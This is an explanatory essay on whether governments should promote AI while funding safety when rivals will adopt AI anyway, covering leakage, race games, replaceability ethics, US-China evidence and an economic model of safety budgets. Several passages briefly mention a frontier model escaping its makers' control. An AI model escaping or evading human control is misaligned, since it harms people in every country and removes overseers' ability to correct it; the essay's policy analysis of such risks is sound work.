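# Pairing AI growth policy with AI safety investment when rival countries will adopt AI anyway

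## The policy question and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments promote artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring faster growth, better public services and stronger armed forces. Many also fund research, testing, computer security and public oversight to make AI less dangerous. These aims can conflict, since a check that makes an AI system safer may also delay it. One popular way to reconcile them is to promote AI at home and fund safety at the same time. Supporters argue that if rivals are going to build and use AI anyway, a country that abstains loses the gains and still faces much of the danger.

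The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a version of this argument. It accepts that the race will continue but argues that the two powers can still make it safer without the United States having to trust China, share its best models or slow its own work. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that American policymakers see a dilemma in which regulation seems to give China the lead and racing ahead seems to invite a catastrophe.

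*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) distinguishes countries that build the most advanced AI from those that mainly use AI built elsewhere. Most countries are in the second group and face a different form of the policy question. Their governments have little say over which models get trained, but they still choose whether to speed up the adoption of AI in schools, banks and ministries. Their rivals may be neighbours competing for the same investment.

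### The argument, premise by premise

The short form of the argument hides several steps. Written out, with the kind of evidence that bears on each, it runs as follows.

1. Rivals will build and use AI whatever this country does. The quantity that matters here is leakage, the share of the AI activity a country gives up that rivals then carry out instead. Full inevitability means leakage of 100%. At 60%, a country that gave up ten projects would leave the world with four fewer. The evidence is the conduct of rival governments and firms, and how far they depend on one another's chips, models and published research.
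2. A country that abstains forfeits the gains. Economic models that weigh extra growth against added risk put a size on the loss.
3. Abstaining leaves much of the danger in place, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross a border. The same economic models have to assume how much of a country's risk comes from abroad.
4. Safety investment at home removes enough of the remaining danger to justify its price. This depends on the share of risk within reach, meaning the part of the total AI risk to a country that its own safety investment can change. If three quarters of the risk comes from models that a country cannot influence, perfect safety at home removes only a quarter. Cost-benefit models bear on this premise, and so do measurements of what safety work costs in money and time.
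5. Promoting AI does not create more danger than the safety spending removes. Formal models of technology races, simulation games and the history of earlier races all test this.
6. Governments will in fact do both. The evidence is the record of national programmes, together with the 2026 dispute over whether to slow the development of stronger models.

The argument assumes that rivals will adopt AI anyway, and that a country that abstains would lose the gains and still face danger. These premises show at most that abstaining is a bad choice. They do not yet favour subsidies over other options, such as leaving AI to the market or restricting only its riskiest forms. The case for active promotion over these depends heavily on the claim that promotion adds little danger of its own.

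There are two main reasons to doubt that claim. First, promoting AI might worsen a race dynamic, in which each competitor cuts safety or moves faster because it expects the others to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an all-out race to AI far beyond human ability would shorten the time left for safety research, draw money away from it and make cooperation between the United States and China much harder. Second, safety spending might lead to risk compensation, in which people take bolder actions because each action has become safer.

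Specialists disagree about whether fast AI development is dangerous in itself, and two chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, take opposite sides. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners, and notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty during which states misjudge one another's progress. On that view, faster development could be steadier if it is also more open.

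The belief that rivals will go ahead regardless is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a race. This country's subsidies can make rivals hurry only if its policies affect what they do, and in that case restraint might slow them. A defender of the argument can reply that rivals speed up under pressure but never slow down without it. That is possible, but it is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

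### Adoption and frontier development

Much confusion comes from using "AI" for two different activities. AI adoption is the use of AI across an economy and government. Frontier development is the training of models more capable than any that exist. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), written from the viewpoint of countries that mostly adopt AI, likewise reserves the term "frontier" for systems that advance the state of the art.

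Suppose a hospital system installs an existing AI model to sort X-rays. If it declined the tool, its patients would wait longer for a reading, and hospitals abroad would carry on as before. The main dangers are missed tumours, leaked records and staff who stop checking the tool's work. These fall on the hospital's own patients, and the hospital can test for them before and after installing the tool. Here the argument for promoting AI and paying for safety looks sound, because the hospital can address most of the risk itself and its purchase is unlikely to lead foreign hospitals to cut back on their own tests.

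The claims that rivals will go ahead regardless and that promotion adds little danger are both much weaker for a laboratory training a model stronger than any other. If someone steals the model, or if it escapes its makers' control, the harm can reach people in every country. The laboratory's safety team works mainly on its own model. Rivals may copy the methods, or shorten their own testing to keep up. Few organisations can afford such a project, so one laboratory's decision to wait reduces the world's development of such models by a larger share than one hospital's decision would reduce the world's use of AI.

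In work on treaties, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw a related distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* between AI in general and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. They expect a superintelligence project to need very large data centres, which other states could observe, and to be separate from the ordinary economy. A government could therefore accept that AI adoption will happen everywhere but dispute that superintelligence will.

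Coming second in developing AI is also different from going without it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a game model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a type of AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, the losing country still gets a positive payoff because it can adopt what the winner built. A country that was never going to lead may lose much more by giving up the technology than by giving up the lead.

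Using AI and developing it partly overlap. The subscription fees hospitals pay for AI help fund the next round of training, and a data centre that serves ordinary customers can often be used to train models too.

### The instruments

Growth policy covers public measures that speed up the building or use of AI. Safety investment is money, staff, computing power or time spent to lower the chance of serious harm from AI. The main instruments of each differ in how they affect the other's goal.

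| Instrument | Main aim | Effect on the other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Growth | Adds capacity for adoption and for frontier training alike |
| Subsidies and tax breaks for AI firms | Growth | Depends on conditions; a grant can require security or testing |
| Government purchasing | Growth | Serves both if contracts set safety standards |
| Lighter rules | Growth | Conflicts where the old rules required safety work |
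| Safety research grants, prizes and tax credits | Safety | Little conflict; some results also make models more capable |
| Security for models and data centres | Safety | Serves both: protects the public and the firm's property |
| Testing and reliability work | Safety | Serves both, until a test holds up a release |
| Expert staff in government | Safety | Serves both: officials buy and regulate with more knowledge |
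| Release delays | Safety | Conflicts |
| Limits on training | Safety | Conflicts, most sharply at the frontier |

Several proposals try to use only policies that serve both growth and safety. Brundage's essay *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, written before Trump's second term, suggests using federal purchasing power to reward safer products, offering prizes and purchase guarantees for safety research, and funding defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also urges the government to hire more AI experts, because the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main centre of AI expertise, had only about ten research scientists. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer a tax credit for safety research. The credit would make this research profitable without making research on more powerful systems unprofitable, so it would avoid the complaint that regulation holds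 back only American firms.

A hospital will not buy an unreliable tool, so reliability work pays for itself at least in part. A release delay is harder to reconcile with growth. The safety-performance tradeoff is the speed or capability a competitor loses by making its AI safer, and competition makes that loss more serious. Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues reports that companies gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held finished models back for many months. Brundage concedes that better-organised testing explains some of the change.

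Even research can be hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some important safety measures may advance capabilities, or require advanced capabilities to carry out. A government that shares its safety results may therefore give up part of its technical lead.

### Two games

Debates about racing use two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back on AI or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

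| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side gains by breaking it. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of many further rounds, gives either side a reason to keep its word.

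In the trust game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can abandon the other and settle for a hare. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry. The only change to the table for the two countries is that the reward for racing alone drops from 5 to 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the AI it had built.

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
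|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to match B. Neither side gains by switching alone if both hold back or if both race, so A's choice depends on how confident it is that B will hold back. With these payoffs, A does better on average by holding back if B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the payoff for joint restraint rises from 3 to 10, that threshold falls to about 11%. Katzke and Futerman use this property to argue that inspections of a superintelligence agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. Other payoffs require more confidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a hare is worth 3 for certain and a shared stag is worth 4, so a hunter should wait for the stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same.

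People who argue "if we don't build it, they will" usually treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this. So does *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. It finds conditions under which a halt on superintelligence serves a state's own interest, but leaves open whether they hold today. For Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating to get there first exceeds the shared risk.

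### External costs and public goods

Both games treat a country as a single decision-maker, but firms do most of the AI development. An external cost is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A laboratory collects the revenue from a powerful model, but if criminals misuse it, much of the damage is an external cost borne by strangers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe, and they blame this mismatch between rewards and risks.

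Safety knowledge has the opposite problem, because people who don't pay for it also benefit. Economists call something a public good, as with clean air, when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A published method for finding dangerous flaws in a model is close to a public good. The benefit that other countries get from it is called a spillover, and it gives governments a reason to let someone else pay for the research.

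Suppose ten countries can each put 1 unit of money into joint research, and every unit yields 3 units of benefit, which all ten share equally. A country gets back only 0.3 from its own payment, so it does better by keeping the money, even though each country would receive 3 if all ten paid. A country with a larger share of the benefit has less reason to keep its money, and one that received more than a third would gain by paying even if no other country did. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for great powers, which might supply some safety for everyone while pursuing their own interests.

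Rivals may also agree to share some safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting of scientists, notes that some safety advances offer little competitive edge. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete.

### Three positions

One position is that governments should both promote AI and invest in safety. The University of Technology Sydney article supports this position, as do the proposals for tax credits and safety prizes.

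A second camp wants to slow or stop frontier development by agreement. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence but would leave ordinary AI use alone. Others favour pacing, which limits how fast model capabilities improve, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance more slowly, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

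The remaining camp would promote AI and leave safety to companies. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that month that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to the same article. When reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Johnson and the supporters of public safety spending both believe that China will not wait, but they disagree about whether companies under that pressure will pay for enough safety on their own.

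## Is rival adoption really inevitable?

People who call rival adoption inevitable may mean that rivals will use AI to some extent, that they will reach the frontier, that they will reach it by a certain date, or that nothing this country does can change these outcomes. The evidence for these claims differs greatly, and a government can accept one and reject the others.

Rivals will almost certainly use AI. Many strong models, especially Chinese ones, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall the copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. It is less clear how fast each country is adopting AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that surveys comparing American and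 Chinese adoption contradict one another. Still, few people on any side of the debate expect a major economy to go without AI, and their disagreement is about frontier development.

### The case for inevitability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he would call for a slower pace later that year. He argued that the recipe is simple, so if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is too valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

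The same essay proposes slowing those countries "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then use that time to build AI more carefully. Amodei thinks rival adoption is almost certain, but that policy can delay it by years.

An older argument, about relative position, comes from *AI Race*, which Prasad and Welch wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk during the 2023 debate over a six-month pause in training. They think that AI, unlike a marathon, is an indefinite race, with no finish line, in which it matters who is ahead at every moment. A country that fell behind might see the gap in national income widen exponentially. China might also see a brief period of parity as its best chance to move against Taiwan, a now-or-never pressure they call "temporal claustrophobia". They would therefore reject a pause even for a country in the lead, unless fears for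 human survival became overwhelming.

This argument doesn't depend on rivals responding to American restraint, because a pause would shrink the American lead even if China kept to its plans. Its weak point is how much harm a temporary loss of position would do, since a country can reverse a loss in an indefinite race as Prasad and Welch themselves define it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a China with superintelligence could disable American nuclear and cyber forces. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that any country would gain such lasting dominance and reports that nuclear security experts doubt it too.

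Sheehan's comments come from Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, an article for which the journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen specialists. It opens with four steps that Thompson often hears in conversations about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't.

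The word "can't" could mean that slowing down would be pointless, because China would build the same thing, or that it would be dangerous, because China would take the lead. Slowing down is pointless only if Chinese work replaces most of what America gives up, but the danger arises even if China changes nothing. Step 3 is ambiguous too, since China might refuse to slow down alone but still accept a deal that binds both countries. Thompson adds that many people who defended American strategy to him in these terms first admitted they were not China experts.

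### What restraint achieves

The idea of leakage comes from climate economics. When one country taxes carbon, some production moves abroad, and the extra emissions there offset part of the cut at home. Across 25 modelling studies, typical estimates of the leakage rate range from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%.

Carbon leakage rates tend to be higher for small countries. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, estimate a rate of about 70% for a carbon tax in Denmark alone. A systematic review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, finds that modelled rates are usually lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. Charging imports for their carbon also lowers the mean estimate, from 14% to 6%.

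Suppose a country gives up 100 units of AI activity, such as 100 large training runs. The last column of the table assumes that rivals take less care, so each of their units is twice as dangerous.

| Rivals add | Leakage | Change in world activity | Change in danger if rivals' units are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | −70 | −40 |
| 70 | 70% | −30 | +40 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | +100 |

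If rivals are equally careful, restraint lowers the danger as long as leakage is below 100%, meaning that rivals replace less than all of the forgone AI adoption. If rivals are twice as risky, leakage must be below 50%, and if they are four times as risky, below 25%. A defender of promotion therefore only has to show moderate leakage to careless rivals.

Leakage is only what rivals add because of the restraint. If a country trains 100 fewer models and a rival still trains the 50 it would have trained anyway, leakage is zero and the world total falls by the full 100. So if it is literally true that "they will do it whatever we do", restraint cuts the total one for one. Restraint achieves nothing only if rivals respond strongly, by taking over the customers, engineers and investment that the country gave up.

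The total matters most for harms that add up, such as fraud, but the date matters more for a single dangerous step, such as the first model that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Even with no leakage, a rival that is three months behind and keeps to its plan will take that step three months after the leader would have, so restraint delays it by about the length of the lead.

The carbon percentages do not apply to AI. Customers can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon, much faster than a cement plant can move, which raises leakage. Shortages of advanced chips lower it, because a rival that cannot buy more chips cannot easily take over the work. The effect of a country's size probably does apply. A small country that gives up model training changes little, while the United States could change a lot because it has most of the leading laboratories.

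Leakage can also be negative, meaning that restraint in one country reduces activity elsewhere. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014) finds that even the sign of carbon leakage depends on modelling assumptions. Leakage in AI would be negative if rivals advance partly by copying the leader.

### What China is trying to build

The Chinese government's stated aims for AI differ from Silicon Valley's. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A month earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he had described the same pattern, with races for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical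 machines.

The spending figures fit this account. The Chinese technology company Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, which averages about nine times as much per company.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, adds that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI. It also has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would need to for a state-led AGI project.

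Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, according to which the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, has the same goal, and that others talk of AI that improves itself. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these statements so seriously. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while American researchers more often imagine a sudden leap in software.

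These accounts are not fully independent. Chan wrote both Brookings pieces, Transformer quotes him, and Sheehan appears in both Transformer and Thompson. The Transformer article also draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who elsewhere calls the US-China race narrative largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Still, the spending gap and the wording of the plans do not depend on anyone's interpretation, and they make it doubtful that Beijing was running an all-out AGI programme by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if AGI looked close, or of how far Chinese companies could get without such a programme.

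### How large the lead is

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, are American, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of the American lead over China. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had since reached 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the other 29 days had passed since then.

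Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Part of the apparent catching up may come from models that do unusually well on familiar questions. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

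Kimi matched what the leader could do three months earlier, so this evidence does not show a rival at the frontier. A laboratory can stay three months behind for years without ever training the most capable model. If the leading laboratories stopped and Moonshot kept its pace, each new level of capability would arrive about three months later than otherwise, or somewhat later than that by the other measures.

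It is much less certain that Moonshot could keep its pace with nobody ahead of it. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can build on American work on alignment and security. Some also use distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Chan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented such campaigns, but adds that distillation has limits and that Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories too, but nobody can tell by how much from a 93-day gap, because a follower that copies and an independent rival moving at the same speed would both produce that gap.

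Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that it is too simple to say China is certain to catch up, because the outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

The claim that nothing this country does can affect rivals is the weakest of the four. In Chan's assessment, American export controls on advanced chips have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. They also drove China to build its own chip industry. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market, but by 2025 Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% of it. Chan expects the controls to delay China without stopping it, and thinks they may speed up its chip industry in the long run. But these effects are only indirect evidence of how China would respond if America held back, because export controls, unlike voluntary restraint, take resources away from a rival.

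### "If I don't, someone else will"

A government that expects rivals to replace whatever it gives up may conclude that taking part in the AI race does no harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover notes that the same excuse would cover working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do it.

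Glover separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first claim with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. By this reasoning, a country that adds slightly to worldwide AI-assisted fraud is responsible for its share of the harm.

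Voting is different, because a vote either tips the election or leaves the result as it was. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the general puzzle that the results are bad if enough people act, yet no single person's act seems to change them. One reply is that if each of 100 acts has an equal chance of being the one that triggers a disaster, each carries a hundredth of the expected harm. That reply helps little when someone else will act in the refuser's place, because refusing then doesn't change the number of acts.

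Glover finds no general principle that defeats the claim that one person's choice makes no difference. Asking "what if everyone did that?" fails because an accurate description of "that" includes the fact that a replacement is waiting. He also rejects the appeal to fairness in cases like voting, because staying home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder. The teaching notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) object that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. Glover also considers what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who said that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He replies that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing.

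Glover thinks side effects are a better answer. The scientist who refuses could do useful research instead. A refusal might also make weapons work less respectable, especially if it came from someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. He pays particular attention to spirals, in which each act changes how many other people do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If all such effects are too weak to matter, Glover accepts the excuse.

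On this reasoning, replaceability excuses an act when the replacement is nearly certain, would come just as soon and would do as much harm, and when refusing would neither influence others nor free resources for something better. Meeting these conditions would excuse the act but would not justify subsidising it. A small country deciding whether to host a data centre that would otherwise go to a neighbouring country comes close to meeting them. An American laboratory about to train the world's strongest model does not, because its nearest foreign replacement is months behind, its rivals watch what it does, and its chips and staff could be used for safety research instead.

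Some people would join a dangerous project to keep a worse person out. Glover's scientist might take the job to work as slowly as possible without being fired. Glover warns that constant pretence at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life. A laboratory that openly aims to be more careful than its rivals avoids this pretence, but it still has to show that it displaces a careless rival rather than adding another competitor.

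### Whether the belief makes itself true

Beliefs about a rival can also start a spiral. In the trust game described earlier, a government holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two governments that each put the chance at 60% will both hold back, but if each puts it at 40%, both will race and feel that events have proved them right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government races whatever it believes about the other, so a belief that rival adoption is inevitable can be self-fulfilling only if the real payoffs at least partly resemble those of the trust game.

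Several authors think this is happening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of essays on AI and security, likewise treats inevitability as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer gives an example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, and China has adopted AI safety rules of its own, but the complaint shows how race talk in one country can weaken supporters of restraint in another.

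American politicians also use the race with China as an argument against regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Companies that want contracts or lighter rules have reasons to exaggerate the threat. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These motives do not make a claim false, but they are a reason to check it, as are earlier technology races in which governments misjudged their rivals.

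To show that the belief is self-fulfilling, researchers would need evidence that China sped up because of American racing. Chinese planning documents might cite American statements as the reason for a new AGI programme, or Beijing might start pooling computing power soon after an American escalation, at a time when the technology had not just improved sharply. Chinese laboratories' growing interest in AGI is not enough evidence, because it coincided with both more talk of a race and much better models. China's drive to make its own chips was clearly a response to American policy, but that policy had actually deprived China of supplies.

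A visible American slowdown would be the best test of whether rival adoption is inevitable. If Chinese laboratories sped up to take over the abandoned work, leakage would be high and the believers in inevitability would be largely right. If they kept the same pace, their plans never depended on the United States. If they slowed down because they had run out of things to copy, they would keep spending and hiring while their models stalled near the old American level. If they slowed down because they no longer feared losing, their spending and hiring should fall too.

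## How much safety spending makes sense if AI is coming anyway

A government that expects AI to arrive regardless of its policies still has to set a safety budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction.

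The paper opens with Covid-19. People in the United States cut back their activity to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and largely as a result, the country lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output). Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. Still, people evidently give up a lot of income to avoid small risks of death. American agencies also place a high value on reducing such risks. When they write safety rules, they value one life saved at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

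### The spending rule

In the model, one decision-maker represents the average person and splits income between consumption and safety. After a period of several years, humanity either goes extinct or survives.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y, c, x | Income, consumption and safety spending per person, with c + x = y |
| s | Safety spending as a share of income, x / y |
| u(c) | Well-being from consuming c |
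| u′(c) | Extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption |
| δ(x) | Chance of extinction if each person spends x on safety |
| β | Weight on the next period's well-being compared with today's |
| V | Well-being over the rest of life if humanity survives |
| η | Percentage fall in δ when safety spending rises by 1% |

The decision-maker chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

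The first term is well-being now. The second is later well-being, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) today and lowers the chance of extinction by −δ′(x), where δ′(x) is the slope of the risk curve. At the best level of spending, the cost of the last dollar equals its benefit:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

To turn this into a rule about shares, multiply both sides by x and divide both by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x / c, which is the same as s / (1 − s). On the right, −δ′(x) × x equals η × δ(x), from the definition of η. The result is:

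s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c) × c)]

The term in square brackets is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in multiples of current consumption. In words, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life.

Jones applies the rule with deliberately low figures. Suppose the risk is 1%, and spending 1% more on safety lowers it by 0.01% of its current level, so η is 0.01. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% as much on safety as on consumption.

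### Results and the test for spending nothing

The rule does not settle the budget by itself, because both the risk and the effectiveness of the next dollar change as spending grows. Jones therefore assumes a particular curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending. α sets how quickly risk falls as total spending rises, with the first dollars reducing it most. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the reducible risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

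In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is reducible, and a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger arrives after ten years, and people care only about their own lives. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which removes two thirds of the reducible risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
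|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is reducible | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the reducible risk | 12.5 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation, as large as today's | 29.5 |

The safety budget that makes sense is smaller if spending is less effective, because each dollar reduces risk by less, and also if spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the risk reduction.

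Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a risk from 0% to 2% and a reducible fraction from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2%, and at least 1% in 65.1%. A government must pick one budget without knowing which run describes its situation, and the average of the best budgets is not necessarily the best one to pick. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones suggested that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

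The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the reducible risk, measured in years of GDP. Ten years from now, an average 40-year-old will have about 30 years left, worth $7.5 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. Multiplying those 120 years by the 1% risk, and by ½ because half the risk is reducible, gives a WTP of 0.6. The test value at baseline is ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were 0.1%, the value would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

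### An apparent error in the cost

These budgets look too high by the model's own figures. At baseline, removing all the reducible risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

The paper's March 2025 draft seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the test value from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget at baseline drops to zero. A simpler calculation supports this. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The 1.8% in the first example would shrink to about 0.2% if the spending had to continue for ten years.

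With that correction, Jones's results apply to risks ten times as large. Spending 15.8% of GDP on safety makes sense for a country that faces a 10% risk of extinction, and 8.3% makes sense for one that faces a 5% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 3.3% by the approximate test, or 2.4% by the full equation.

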